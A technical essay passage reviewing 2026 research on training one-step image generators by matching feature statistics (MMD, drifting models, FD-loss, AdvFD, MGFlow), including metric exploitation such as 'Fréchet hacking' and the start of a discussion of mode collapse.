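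An MMD of zero guarantees a perfect match only if the kernel is characteristic. *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models* (2026) defines this property using the smoothed version of a distribution, $\hat{p}(x) = \int k(x, y)\,p(y)\,dy$, which is the average similarity between the point $x$ and examples from $p$. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different smoothed versions. MMD measures the distance between the smoothed versions of $p$ and $q$, so with a characteristic kernel it is zero only when $p = q$.

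The Gaussian kernel is characteristic because smoothing with it weakens fine detail but never removes it completely, so in principle we could undo the smoothing. The kernel $(1 + xy)^2$ is not characteristic, because smoothing with it gives $1 + 2x\,E[y] + x^2 E[y^2]$, which depends only on the mean and the mean square. The bell curve would therefore get an MMD of zero.

In theory, then, a fixed Gaussian kernel rules out the same degenerate solutions as the ideal discriminator, and it doesn't require training a second network against the generator.

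### Why the signal is weak in high dimensions

The guarantee applies only when the discrepancy is computed from unlimited data and is exactly zero. A discrepancy estimated from a batch of examples may not indicate how to improve the generator.

Many image generators work on a compressed version of the image with 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. Suppose these numbers are independent standard Gaussians. The squared distance between two random images is then about 8,192, with a standard deviation of only 181, or 2%. If the kernel is narrow, for example $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$, the similarity of a typical pair is about $e^{-4096}$, and the generator gets no useful gradient. If the kernel is wide enough to give an average pair a similarity of 0.37, most pairs have a similarity between 0.36 and 0.38. The loss then mostly reflects differences in the overall mean. Other differences affect only those small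 variations in similarity, which are hard to estimate from a batch of a few dozen images.

This probably explains why early results were limited. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) trained generators on MMD alone, using either raw pixels or the codes of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images). The method worked on small datasets such as handwritten digits.

Other researchers looked for better statistics. *Learning Implicit Generative Models with the Method of Learned Moments* (2018) matched the averages of a network's hidden units and of the gradients of its output, but retrained the network from time to time, so the statistics stayed fixed only between updates. In *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Matching Perceptual Features* (2019), dos Santos, Mroueh and colleagues matched the means and covariances of features from a frozen pretrained network. Much of the 2026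 work also matches statistics of frozen pretrained features, at a larger scale.

### What made the drifting method work

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, trained an image generator by computing, for each generated example $x$, a direction in which it should move:

$$V(x) = \frac{E_p[k(x, y)\,y]}{E_p[k(x, y)]} - \frac{E_q[k(x, y)\,y]}{E_q[k(x, y)]}$$

The first fraction is a weighted average of the real examples, with the most weight on those closest to $x$. The second is the same average over generated examples. The drift $V$ therefore pulls each output towards nearby real examples and pushes it away from nearby generated ones. At each step, the generator learns to produce $x + V(x)$ from the seed that previously gave $x$. When $p = q$, the two averages cancel and the outputs stop moving.

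Following the gradient of MMD also pulls outputs towards real examples and pushes them away from each other, but without the denominators. Deng and colleagues could therefore start from plain MMD and add their changes one at a time. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that the Inception network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better.

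| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| MMD on the compressed images | 214.6 |
| The same kind of comparison on features from a frozen network | 18.61 |
| With a normalised drift and guidance | 10.72 |
| With the denominators in the formula for $V$ | 8.46 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the features. The frozen network had learned to fill in missing parts of images, and the loss used its features at several scales and locations. Images with similar content are close together in such a feature space, so the kernel's values reflect how similar two images are. Deng and colleagues could not get their method to work on ImageNet without a feature network. Using a larger network that had trained for longer and had also learned to classify images lowered the FID from 8.46 to 3.36.

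The next change rescales the drift to a standard size and adds guidance, which also pushes generated images away from real images of other classes to make them more typical of their own.

The denominators matter most for outputs far from any real example. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, an output at 10 gets almost no pull from a real example at 0, because their similarity is $e^{-50}$. Dividing by the total similarity cancels this factor and restores the full pull.

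The number of examples also made a large difference, as the argument about weak signals suggests. With 64 generated images per class in each batch, the FID was 20.43 when they were compared with a single real image and 8.46 when they were compared with 64. The push between generated examples was also essential, since the FID was 177.14 without it.

After longer training with a larger generator, the method reached an FID of 1.54. The Inception network and the best feature network had both been trained on ImageNet's class labels, which could artificially improve the score, but the method still reached 1.72 when the feature network was not trained on labels.

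The MMD baseline is Deng and colleagues' own reimplementation, and its score of 214.6 may understate what MMD can do. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) found that classical MMD becomes a strong objective once its averages are estimated well. Its method, iRDM, uses the feature spaces of many networks to compare large batches of newly generated images with a summary of the real data that it computes once. It turned FLUX.2 [klein], a text-to-image model that normally takes four steps per image, into a one-step model with better scores on two standard benchmarks. *ViRDM* (2026) extends the approach to video.

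### Can the drift be zero when the distributions differ?

For MMD with a characteristic kernel, the loss is zero only if the distributions match. The drifting method uses a changed formula that no longer guarantees this. Its loss is the average squared drift of the generated outputs, which could in principle be zero even if the generator has the wrong distribution.

*Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026) gives a small counterexample with a Gaussian kernel. The real data are 0 and 1, each half the time, and the generator has two equally likely outputs, at about −1.33 and 0.74. The drift is zero at both real data points. Swapping the two distributions only reverses the sign of the drift, so if the data are −1.33 and 0.74 and the generator produces 0 and 1, neither output moves and the loss is zero. This balance is unstable because the drift carries the output at 0 further away if it shifts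 slightly, so training would be unlikely to stop there.

With a Gaussian kernel, the two distributions must be equal if the drift is zero everywhere, not only at a few points. This is because $V$ is proportional to the difference between the gradients of $\log \hat{p}$ and $\log \hat{q}$, so zero drift everywhere makes the smoothed distributions equal, and because the kernel is characteristic, the originals are equal too. Deng and colleagues instead used a Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-y\|/\tau}$, which worked slightly better in their experiments. *A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) pointed out that the Gaussian argument doesn't automatically apply to the Laplace kernel. Deng and colleagues proved the result for this kernel only when both distributions are Gaussian, and they list the general case as open. *Identifiability and Stability of Generative Drifting in the Companion-Elliptic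 Kernel Family* (2026) has since proved it for all probability distributions.

Even so, a trained generator's drift is only approximately zero. *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models* (2026) shows that the distributions can differ greatly despite a small drift when the problem is badly conditioned, meaning that some large differences between them barely affect the drift.

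For image generators, theory and practice also differ in which part of the loss matters most. The full loss adds up the drifts in many feature spaces and one in the original space. Different images can have the same features, so Deng and colleagues rely on the original space for their guarantee. But they couldn't get the method to work in that space alone. Its term gives a very weak signal, and the generator learns mostly from the features.

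### The Fréchet distance as a training loss

The work on FD-loss goes back to a much shorter list of moments. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, match only the mean and covariance of image features. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance for real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for generated ones, the Fréchet distance is

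$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

For a single number, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With real data of 2 and 8, a generator that produces 4 and 6 has a distance of (3 − 1)² = 4. The bell curve has a distance of 0, so the formula itself has the same weakness as the simplest moment-matching loss.

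Moment matching with richer statistics gets its power from the features. Inception computes 2,048 features per image, which have 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. Each feature is also a complicated function of the pixels, so its mean and variance depend on much more than the pixels' means and variances.

### Statistics from many images, gradients from few

FID had been the standard score for image generators for years, but using it directly as a loss seemed impractical. A reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, and computing gradients through all of them at every step would take far too much computation. A single batch of 1,024 images is much too small, because a covariance matrix estimated from it has a rank of at most 1,023, so the generated images appear not to vary in at least half of the 2,048 feature directions. When Yang and colleagues trained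 on batch estimates, the generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

Their solution is to estimate the statistics from many images but compute gradients for only the current batch. In one version, the features of recent images wait in a queue. Each step adds the new batch, removes the oldest one and computes the distance over the whole queue, treating the older features as constants. The other version keeps a running average of the mean, and does the same for the products of features that give the covariance:

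$$\mu_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\mu_g + 0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

This works because training needs many images only to estimate how the generator's average feature differs from that of real images. Once the direction of this difference is known, a small batch is enough to work out how changing the parameters would move the outputs along it.

A queue of 50,000 images brought the FID down to 0.89, and the running average reached 0.81. A queue of 500,000 images gave an FID of 1.22, still better than at the start, but other measures of quality got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the age of the features, which came from earlier versions of the generator. They suggest that the running average does better because it gives recent images more weight. But at a decay rate of 0.999, the features in the running average are on average about 1,000 updates old, compared with about 240 for the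 longest queue, so age can't be the whole explanation.

### What FD-loss achieved

Yang and colleagues tested FD-loss on several existing generators, including pMF-B, which produces an image in a single step, and JiT-B, a diffusion model. JiT-B starts from noise and removes it gradually, normally using about 200 network evaluations per image. FD-loss training turned it into a one-step generator.

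FID alone is a poor measure of success when it is also the training loss. Real images from ImageNet's held-out validation set have an FID of 1.68 relative to the training set, so a generator with an FID of 0.81 scores better than real photographs. Yang and colleagues therefore also evaluated the images with six networks. For each network, they divided the generated images' Fréchet distance from the training set by the validation images' distance. They then averaged the six ratios, so the validation images score exactly 1.

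Training on Inception features alone for 50 epochs lowered pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, but its six-network ratio only fell from 13.70 to 10.81. The ratio fell to 4.20, with an FID of 0.94, when training used Inception, SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of images) together.

Some of this improvement is expected because the loss used three of the six networks. The other three are a fairer test because their features were held out. The ratio fell from 1.93 to 0.85 for ConvNeXt, from 10.13 to 4.65 for DINOv2, and from 23.30 to 9.81 for CLIP. Matching the means and covariances of three networks' features therefore also made the images more realistic as measured by the held-out networks. But with a CLIP ratio of almost 10, the images are still far from real ones.

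Training for 100 epochs gave these results:

| Generator | Networks in the loss | FID | Six-network ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| pMF-B | Before FD-loss | 3.31 | 13.70 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| pMF-B | Inception | 0.77 | 10.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| pMF-B | All three | 0.85 | 3.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| JiT-B | Before FD-loss | 3.71 | 15.65 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
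| JiT-B | Inception | 0.76 | 22.48 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| JiT-B | All three | 1.00 | 5.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

With only Inception in the loss, JiT-B's FID improved greatly, but its six-network ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48. These ratios aren't quite comparable, because the original model used about 200 evaluations per image and the trained one used a single evaluation. For a larger version, JiT-L, Yang and colleagues also report the one-step ratio before further training, which was 214.75. Training on Inception features lowered it to 12.86, compared with 10.73 for the original many-step model. So the Inception statistics were enough to turn near-noise into recognisable images, but not to preserve the quality of the slower model. With all three networks in the loss, the one-step JiT-L had a ratio of 3.29, much better than the original model's.

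The largest one-step model, pMF-H, reached a ratio of 1.89 after training on all three networks. The large drifting model has an FID of 1.53 in the same evaluation but a ratio of 10.92.

### Did the generated images spread out too much?

Precision and recall give some evidence on whether moment matching makes a generator's outputs too spread out. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in a feature space, so it is low when many generated images are unlike any real ones. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, so it is low when the generator misses part of the real variety.

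Before FD-loss, pMF-B had higher precision and lower recall than real validation images, which means its outputs varied too little. Afterwards, both scores were close to those of real images. The same happened with JiT-B, although its recall reached only 0.60 with all three networks. The outputs became more varied, but precision never fell below the 0.75 of real images.

So matching fixed statistics doesn't inevitably lead to too much spreading. One likely reason is that the Fréchet distance has a target for the covariance, so the loss goes up whether the features vary more or less than they do in real images. The exposure loss in the fund study has no such term, so holding 400 stocks instead of 40 doesn't raise it. The comparison isn't exact, because over-diversification happens within one portfolio and the covariance describes a whole collection of images.

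Precision and recall can also miss serious problems. The version of JiT-B trained only on Inception features has almost exactly the same precision and recall as real images, yet its six-network ratio is the worst in the table.

Yang and colleagues also asked seventeen people to compare pairs of nine-image grids and choose the one with higher visual fidelity, collecting 2,929 votes. The participants preferred the FD-loss versions to the original generators for all three model families. They still preferred real photographs to even the best generator. These judgments are good evidence that the improvement isn't just an artefact of the scores. But all the FD-loss models in the comparison had trained on three networks, so the votes don't show whether people would prefer the Inception-only versions. Grids of nine images also reveal little about variety.

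### How much depends on the starting point

These generators could all produce good images before FD-loss, at least when they used many steps. Their original training gave them a target for each individual image, and FD-loss then adjusted the trained generators. The experiments therefore show that moment matching can improve a good generator, but not that it can train one from random parameters, where many bad solutions with the right statistics might be easier to reach.

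Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that the starting model matters. In *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation*, they applied FD-loss to JiT checkpoints from early in its original training, and it diverged completely. Their own method, also a form of moment matching, still converged.

It replaces the stored averages with networks that learn them. To see how a network can learn a covariance, mix each real example half and half with Gaussian noise and train a linear model to predict the example minus the noise from the mixture. If the data have variance $\sigma^2$, the best model has the slope

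$$\frac{2(\sigma^2 - 1)}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

The slope is 1.6 for the data 2 and 8, which have a variance of 9, and 0 for the data 4 and 6, which have a variance of 1. The variance can therefore be recovered from the slope, and in higher dimensions the covariance can be recovered from the corresponding matrix. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that a polynomial model of degree $n$ determines all moments up to order $n + 1$, although their method uses only the linear case.

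Training alternates between these networks and the generator, as in a GAN, but the networks are trained to estimate the moments accurately rather than to increase the difference. The functions whose moments they estimate come from frozen feature networks, so this is still moment matching with fixed statistics.

With the same three feature networks as FD-loss, the method lowered the six-network ratio from 5.53 to 3.91 for JiT-B and from 2.65 to 1.79 for JiT-H, the largest version. The gains for pMF were small.

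A larger advantage is that the networks can learn separate moments for each text prompt. Ordinary FD-loss compares all generated images with all real ones, so a generator can match the statistics even if its images don't fit their prompts. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right colours and positions, a one-step version of the FLUX.2 [klein] base model scored 0.749 with moments shared across all prompts and 0.833 with separate ones. Starting from the four-step model, the method reached 0.846, compared with 0.826 for iRDM, which in theory matches all moments. Liu, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that two moments are enough in a good feature space, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

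When the researchers matched the first two moments of raw pixels or of a standard compressed representation, the images had no coherent structure. The same method reached an FID of 3.13 with a representation built on a network that recognises image content. The researchers also report that their method can't yet train a generator from scratch.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, found a much simpler way to prepare a generator. They first trained a network to restore images from a mixture of 20% image and 80% noise. They then gave it pure noise and trained it to match the distribution of real features, with no discriminator at any stage. Their largest model reached an FID of 1.19. A drifting model of similar size used about six times as much training compute and scored 1.61 in the same evaluation.

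An experiment with different amounts of noise shows how much the first stage contributes. With 80% noise, the FID after a shorter second stage was 1.65. With 100% noise, the input contains no information about the image, so the network can't learn to restore it, and the FID after the same second stage was 65.08. The drifting results show that training from scratch is possible, but it takes much longer and needs several extra techniques.

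The choice of distance mattered less. Park and colleagues mainly used an optimal-transport loss, which matches generated features to real ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then reduces that distance. This gave a smaller model an FID of 1.38, compared with 1.85 for MMD with a Laplace kernel. But the average ratio over five networks that neither loss used was practically the same, at 11.23 and 11.22.

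The importance of the starting point fits the result for factor-tilt, the baseline in the fund study that began with a real portfolio.

### Data without pretrained networks

The image results all depend on networks that have learned from large collections of photographs. Portfolios have no standard equivalent, and Deng and colleagues mention the lack of such a network as a possible drawback of their method. Their method did work without a feature network on robot control, where the outputs have far fewer dimensions, and it often matched or beat a diffusion model that needed 100 evaluations for each action. A portfolio of 500 weights has more dimensions than a robot's actions but fewer than an image, so a fixed kernel on the raw weights might or might not give a strong enough signal.

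*GEM-T* (2025) shows that simple statistics can work well for tables of data. It measures how pairs and larger groups of columns vary together, then generates rows from the highest-entropy distribution that reproduces these statistics. The same principle gave the random graph models their two peaks. GEM-T matched or beat deep neural networks on 23 of 34 public datasets, with far fewer parameters. The columns first need a suitable transformation, much as the karate club model worked well only with the square root of the number of two-stars.

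## What goes wrong when fixed image statistics are optimised hard, and does a learned one help?

Adding a single pattern of noise to every image can lower a generator's FID while making all the images worse. Gao and colleagues froze pMF-B, one of the one-step generators from the previous section, and learned such a pattern with FID as the only objective. The FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, but the images had clearly visible high-frequency artifacts, meaning fine detail that doesn't belong.

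The generator didn't change, so the whole improvement came from the noise. Inception's features must respond to the pattern, or the FID would have stayed the same. The FID probably improved because the pattern shifts the features of all images in roughly the same direction, which happens to offset an error the generator already had.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect to this deliberate attack. Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B with FD-loss on Inception features alone and also evaluated the images with CLIP, which was not used in training. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Both measurements follow the same one-step generator through a single run, whereas the earlier figures for Inception-only training of JiT-B compared a many-step model with a one-step model. The new figures are therefore better evidence that the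 training itself caused the damage.

Gao and colleagues call this "Fréchet hacking". It is a degenerate solution in which individual images have artifacts. This is different from over-diversification, because a set of images can have artifacts throughout and still have the right amount of variety.

Yang and colleagues had already noticed a milder form of the problem. When they trained pMF-B on one feature network at a time, the version trained on Inception had the lowest FID but not the best-looking samples. Versions trained on newer networks had better object structure. Training on SigLIP alone more than doubled the FID, to 7.71, but lowered the six-network ratio from 13.70 to 5.85.

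FID and image quality can also diverge when the model isn't trained on FID. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) examines Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model that removes noise in steps. With more steps, its images score higher on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality, but their FID relative to COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, gets worse. Lee and Kim split the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. Two thirds of the increase lay along a single direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The generated images were already simpler than COCO's, and the extra steps made them simpler still. The worse FID reflects a real difference between the two collections, but that difference doesn't make any single image look bad.

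### Thousands of copies of one picture

In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked the statistics without using a generator. They started with a recipe for a small set of points with exactly the same mean and covariance as a given distribution, and therefore a Fréchet distance of zero from it. For a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, the recipe gives the points 2 and 8 in equal proportions.

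In more dimensions, the recipe places two points along each eigenvector $u_i$ of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, one on either side of the mean:

$$\mu \pm \sqrt{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}\;u_i, \quad \text{each with probability } \frac{\lambda_i}{2\,\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$, and $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. For example, if the variances in two directions are 9 and 1, all four points lie √10 from the mean. The two points on the first axis have a total probability of 90%, so the variance along that axis is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The two on the second axis have the remaining 10%, so the variance there is 0.1 × 10 = 1. For Inception's 2,048 features, the recipe produces 4,096 points.

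The experiment began with 4,096 copies of one image. Berthet and colleagues adjusted the pixels of each copy so that its Inception features moved towards one of the 4,096 points. The adjustments were too small to see, and the paper's illustration has to multiply them by 100 to make them visible. A person looking at the batch would still see the same picture 4,096 times, but most of the distance to the real data had disappeared:

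| Metric | What it compares | Share of the original value left |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Means and covariances | 11.2% |
| Mean-only FID | Means | 2.6% |
| Sliced FID | Mean and spread along random directions | 4.2% |
| MMD | Average similarities under a Gaussian kernel | 12.2% |
| MIND | Whole distributions along random directions | 31.1% |

The paper proposes a metric called MIND. To compute it, we pick a random direction in feature space, project the real and generated features onto it, and sort both lists. We then average the squared differences between values of the same rank, and repeat this for many directions. The underlying distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Comparing the bell curve with 2 and 8 this way gives about 3.6, whereas the Fréchet distance is 0. MIND also takes less computation, since 5,000 images are enough for a stable value.

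More surprisingly, MMD fell almost as far as FID, even though MMD with a Gaussian kernel is also zero only for a perfect match. The kernel may have been so wide that MMD mostly reflected the difference in means. But the attack also exploits the feature network. Inception can give nearly identical pictures very different features, and once these move closer to those of real images, most distances computed from them will fall. Even MIND fell by more than two thirds, and an attack aimed at MIND instead of the mean and covariance would probably lower it further.

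A better formula therefore solves only part of the problem. Gao and colleagues keep the Fréchet formula and change the features.

### A feature network that keeps training

Their method, AdvFD, uses the same three frozen networks as FD-loss (SigLIP, Inception and MAE) and adds a fourth, trainable one. This network starts as a copy of Inception. Training alternates between the generator and the extra network:

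1. Generate a batch of images and compute the Fréchet distance in each of the four feature spaces.
2. Update the generator to reduce a weighted sum of these distances. The trainable network's term has a weight of 0.10 for JiT and 0.05 for pMF.
3. After every second generator update, hold the generator fixed and update the trainable network so that its Fréchet distance between real and generated images grows.

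If the generator starts adding a noise pattern that the frozen features don't penalise, the third step can change the trainable features until the pattern shows up in their mean or covariance. Training then pushes the generator to remove it.

However, there is a much easier way to enlarge the distance. Multiplying all the features by $c$ multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$, so the network could increase it without limit and reveal nothing new about the images. A Wasserstein critic has the same problem with its scores, which is why it needs the Lipschitz limit. AdvFD instead rescales the features, a step called whitening:

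$$\bar\psi(x) = (\Sigma_p + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}\,(\psi(x) - \mu_p)$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, and $\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features. After whitening, the real features have mean 0 and variance about 1 in every direction.

In the example with 2 and 8 as the real data and 4 and 6 as the generator's output, whitening subtracts 5 and divides by 3. The real values become −1 and 1, the generated ones become −1/3 and 1/3, and the distance is 4/9. If the network multiplies its features by 10, the raw distance rises from 4 to 400, but the whitened distance is still 4/9.

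The constant $\epsilon$, set to 0.001, prevents division by almost zero in directions where real images hardly vary, so whitening can stretch a direction by a factor of at most 32. The cancellation isn't perfect in practice, partly because $\mu_p$ and $\Sigma_p$ are running averages that lag behind the network. Gao and colleagues therefore keep the network's updates small, with a very low learning rate and a cap on the size of the gradient. This probably also limits the search to feature networks fairly similar to the original Inception, far fewer than the ideal discriminator in the theory could choose from.

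AdvFD still compares only means and covariances, so generated images that match both in all four current feature spaces have a loss of zero, whatever else is wrong with them. Its advantage is that the features can change. Suppose the real data are 2 and 8 and the generator produces the bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. With $x$ itself as the feature, the Fréchet distance is 0. If the network learns the feature $(x-5)^3$, the real values become −27 and 27. The bell curve's transformed values also have a mean of 0, but their standard deviation is √15 (about 3.9) times as large, and the whitened distance is about 8.3. However, the network isn't guaranteed to learn such a feature.

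### What do the controls show?

Gao and colleagues ran their controls on JiT-B. The table gives FID and three averages of the ratios. The held-out networks are again ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The last column is computed from the two before it.

| Training | FID | Six networks | Three held-out networks | Three training networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 | 2.61 |
| FD-loss for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 | 6.77 |
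| Extra network, frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 | 13.33 |
| Extra network, trainable (AdvFD) | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 | 1.81 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 | 76.46 |
| FD-loss with a patch discriminator | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 | 2.24 |
| FD-loss with DMD | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 | 5.05 |

AdvFD improved the held-out ratio by 29%, which is good evidence that the generator did more than fit another target. However, the ratio of 6.03 is still far from the 1.00 of real images.

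Whitening is essential. Without it, the scale of the trainable features grew by several orders of magnitude relative to the frozen ones, and image quality collapsed. Whitening only the frozen networks' features didn't prevent this and gave an FID of 13.49.

The frozen control starts the extra network from the same weights but leaves out the third training step, so the network is never updated. Every score got worse without the updates, so the benefit of AdvFD can't come just from having a fourth network in the loss. The mutual-fund study has no such control, because removing its critic also removed the information about individual weights.

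But the frozen version did suspiciously badly. Its held-out ratio barely changed, from 8.45 to 8.71, while the average ratio on the training networks rose from 2.61 to 13.33. Even the FID got worse, although the added network was a second copy of the one that FID uses. A redundant term should have left the results roughly unchanged. This one seems to have interfered with the other three, perhaps because whitening gives equal weight to directions in which real images vary a lot and directions in which they hardly vary.

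A smaller weight might have avoided this. For the trainable network, Gao and colleagues tried four weights and got the best result with 0.10. At 0.20, the six-network ratio was 5.46, almost back to the level of plain FD-loss. They report only one result for the frozen network, so we don't know how well it would do with a weight tuned for it.

The longer FD-loss run took as much computing time as AdvFD but came out worse than the shorter run, so extra training time doesn't explain AdvFD's advantage. The longer run isn't an example of Fréchet hacking, in which scores on the training networks keep improving while held-out scores get worse. Here the training networks' ratio worsened from 2.61 to 6.77, and the held-out ratio changed by only 2%. The optimisation itself seems to have gone wrong, and the paper doesn't discuss why.

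### An ordinary discriminator did not help

The patch discriminator is the most important control for the general claim about adversarial training. This standard GAN component scores each small patch of an image as real or generated, so it might be expected to catch local artifacts. When Gao and colleagues added it to FD-loss, the FID and the training networks' ratio improved, but the held-out ratio worsened from 8.45 to 8.90.

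So training against a learned opponent isn't enough by itself. Of the methods in the table, the patch discriminator is the most similar to the critic in the fund study, because both give scores. It didn't improve the held-out ratio, so it is hard to cite AdvFD as support for critics in general. The evidence supports one design, in which a pretrained feature network learns under a whitened Fréchet distance. The patch discriminator might have worked better with a different setting, but the paper reports only one, as it does for the frozen network.

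Distribution matching distillation (DMD) also uses a learned critic. It reduced the held-out ratio by 20%, to 6.75, the second-best result in the table. Gao and colleagues call this gain limited and note that the FID got worse. Both are true, but DMD did fairly well if held-out networks are the better test.

The starting weights of AdvFD's extra network matter too. When it had Inception's architecture but random initial weights, the held-out ratio was 7.63, a 10% improvement over FD-loss. Gao and colleagues suggest that a random network first has to learn basic visual features and can more easily enlarge the distance through low-level shortcuts. Much of AdvFD's benefit therefore depends on Inception's pretraining. Starting from SigLIP or MAE gave held-out ratios of about 7.4, but the comparison with Inception isn't quite fair because memory limits restricted training in those networks to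 a small set of added parameters.

### No repeated runs or human ratings

Gao and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. For the three JiT models, AdvFD lowered the held-out ratio by 29% to 41% relative to FD-loss, which is probably too much to be chance. For the three pMF models, it lowered the ratio by only 6% to 7%. The ratio fell each time, which helps, but a few repeated runs would have made the improvement much more convincing. In the experiments with different weights, the six-network ratio went from 4.51 to 4.68, 3.92 and 5.46 as the weight rose from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. This unevenness could be random variation between runs or a real sensitivity to the weight.

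The paper has no human ratings either. Its claim that AdvFD removes visible artifacts rests on the ratios and on example images, which the researchers say look cleaner. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the ratios, warn that they do not replace human evaluation. Each ratio is a Fréchet distance, so it can miss any flaw that doesn't change the mean and covariance of the features. Using held-out networks makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Yang and colleagues asked people to compare images from FD-loss with the originals, and a similar comparison between FD-loss and AdvFD would be the most useful next experiment.

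### Frozen features can do as well

Better methods for matching frozen features turn out to give about the same improvement as AdvFD, without an adversary. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, compare several methods that all use SigLIP, Inception and MAE and train for 100 epochs. One is AMFD, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues, which trains networks to estimate moments accurately. Another is their own method, MGFlow. These are the ratios on the three held-out networks:

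| Generator | FD-loss | AdvFD | AMFD | MGFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 8.45 | 6.03 | 6.13 | 5.70 |
| JiT-L | 5.46 | 3.20 | 3.12 | 2.96 |
| JiT-H | 4.44 | 2.93 | 2.78 | 2.57 |
| pMF-B | 4.49 | 4.22 | 4.20 | 3.76 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.24 |
| pMF-H | 2.69 | 2.50 | 2.30 | 1.88 |

AMFD matches or beats AdvFD on every generator except JiT-B, where it is slightly behind. MGFlow has the best ratio for all six generators. The six-network ratios for JiT-B are also close, at 3.92 for AdvFD, 3.91 for AMFD and 3.70 for MGFlow. AdvFD has the lowest FID of the three (0.79, compared with 0.95 and 1.28), but a low FID is weaker evidence of image quality given that a noise pattern can produce one.

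MGFlow uses a richer set of fixed statistics. Before training, it sorts the real features into overlapping Gaussian clusters, then matches each cluster separately. For the data 2 and 8, two clusters would sit at 2 and at 8, and the bell curve would no longer match. The version in the table combines a single Gaussian with sets of 4 and 16 clusters.

Matching each cluster separately can leave the clusters in the wrong proportions. If the generator produces 2 nine times out of ten and 8 the rest of the time, each cluster still looks correct by itself. When the clusters are far apart, the most direct version of the method gives almost no signal to move outputs from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide every generated batch between the clusters in the same proportions as the real data, then move each image's features towards its assigned cluster. In a short test on JiT-B with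 Inception features and four clusters, this lowered the six-network ratio from 173.56 to 23.27.

In another short test, Zhang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception features only and evaluated it with the five other networks. The average ratio fell from 15.04 with a single Gaussian to 13.08 with the combined set of clusters. More detailed statistics in the same frozen feature space therefore also improved the images modestly on measures that the training didn't use.

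Zhang and colleagues took the AdvFD and AMFD scores from the original papers instead of running those methods themselves, which weakens the comparison with AdvFD. They also changed how the losses from the three networks are weighted, so the clusters may not account for all of MGFlow's advantage. Even so, two methods with frozen features reached AdvFD's level. A trainable feature network can improve on FD-loss, but it isn't necessary for an improvement of this size.

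## Does adversarial training produce too little diversity instead?

Suppose training against a critic has led the generator to produce portfolios of 40 stocks at 2.5% each, like every real fund in the made-up market. These portfolios have the right exposure and concentration, but they may all contain the same 40 stocks, while real managers hold many different sets. This failure is called mode collapse. A mode is a region where real examples are common, such as one kind of image, and a collapsed generator covers only some of the modes.

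Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) point out in *PacGAN* that researchers use "mode collapse" for two different problems. A generator may never produce some kinds of examples found in the real data, or it may turn very different seeds into nearly the same output. Either can happen without the other. Their analysis concerns the first problem.

### How a generator collapses

With the data 2 and 8, each half the time, a generator can collapse like this:

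1. The generator produces only 2. The best discriminator gives 2 a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 of being real, and gives 8 a probability of 1.
2. The discriminator has therefore noticed that 2 is too common. But it scores one number at a time, so every output at 2 gets the same score and the same push towards 8. Nothing in the signal keeps half of the outputs where they are.
3. All the outputs move to 8. The discriminator now learns to give 8 a probability of 1/3 and 2 a probability of 1, and the generator moves back.

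Every output can be good, yet the generator never produces both numbers at the same point in training. Collapse isn't inevitable, because a real network responds differently to different seeds, so some outputs may change while others stay the same.

### Counting distinct images with the birthday paradox

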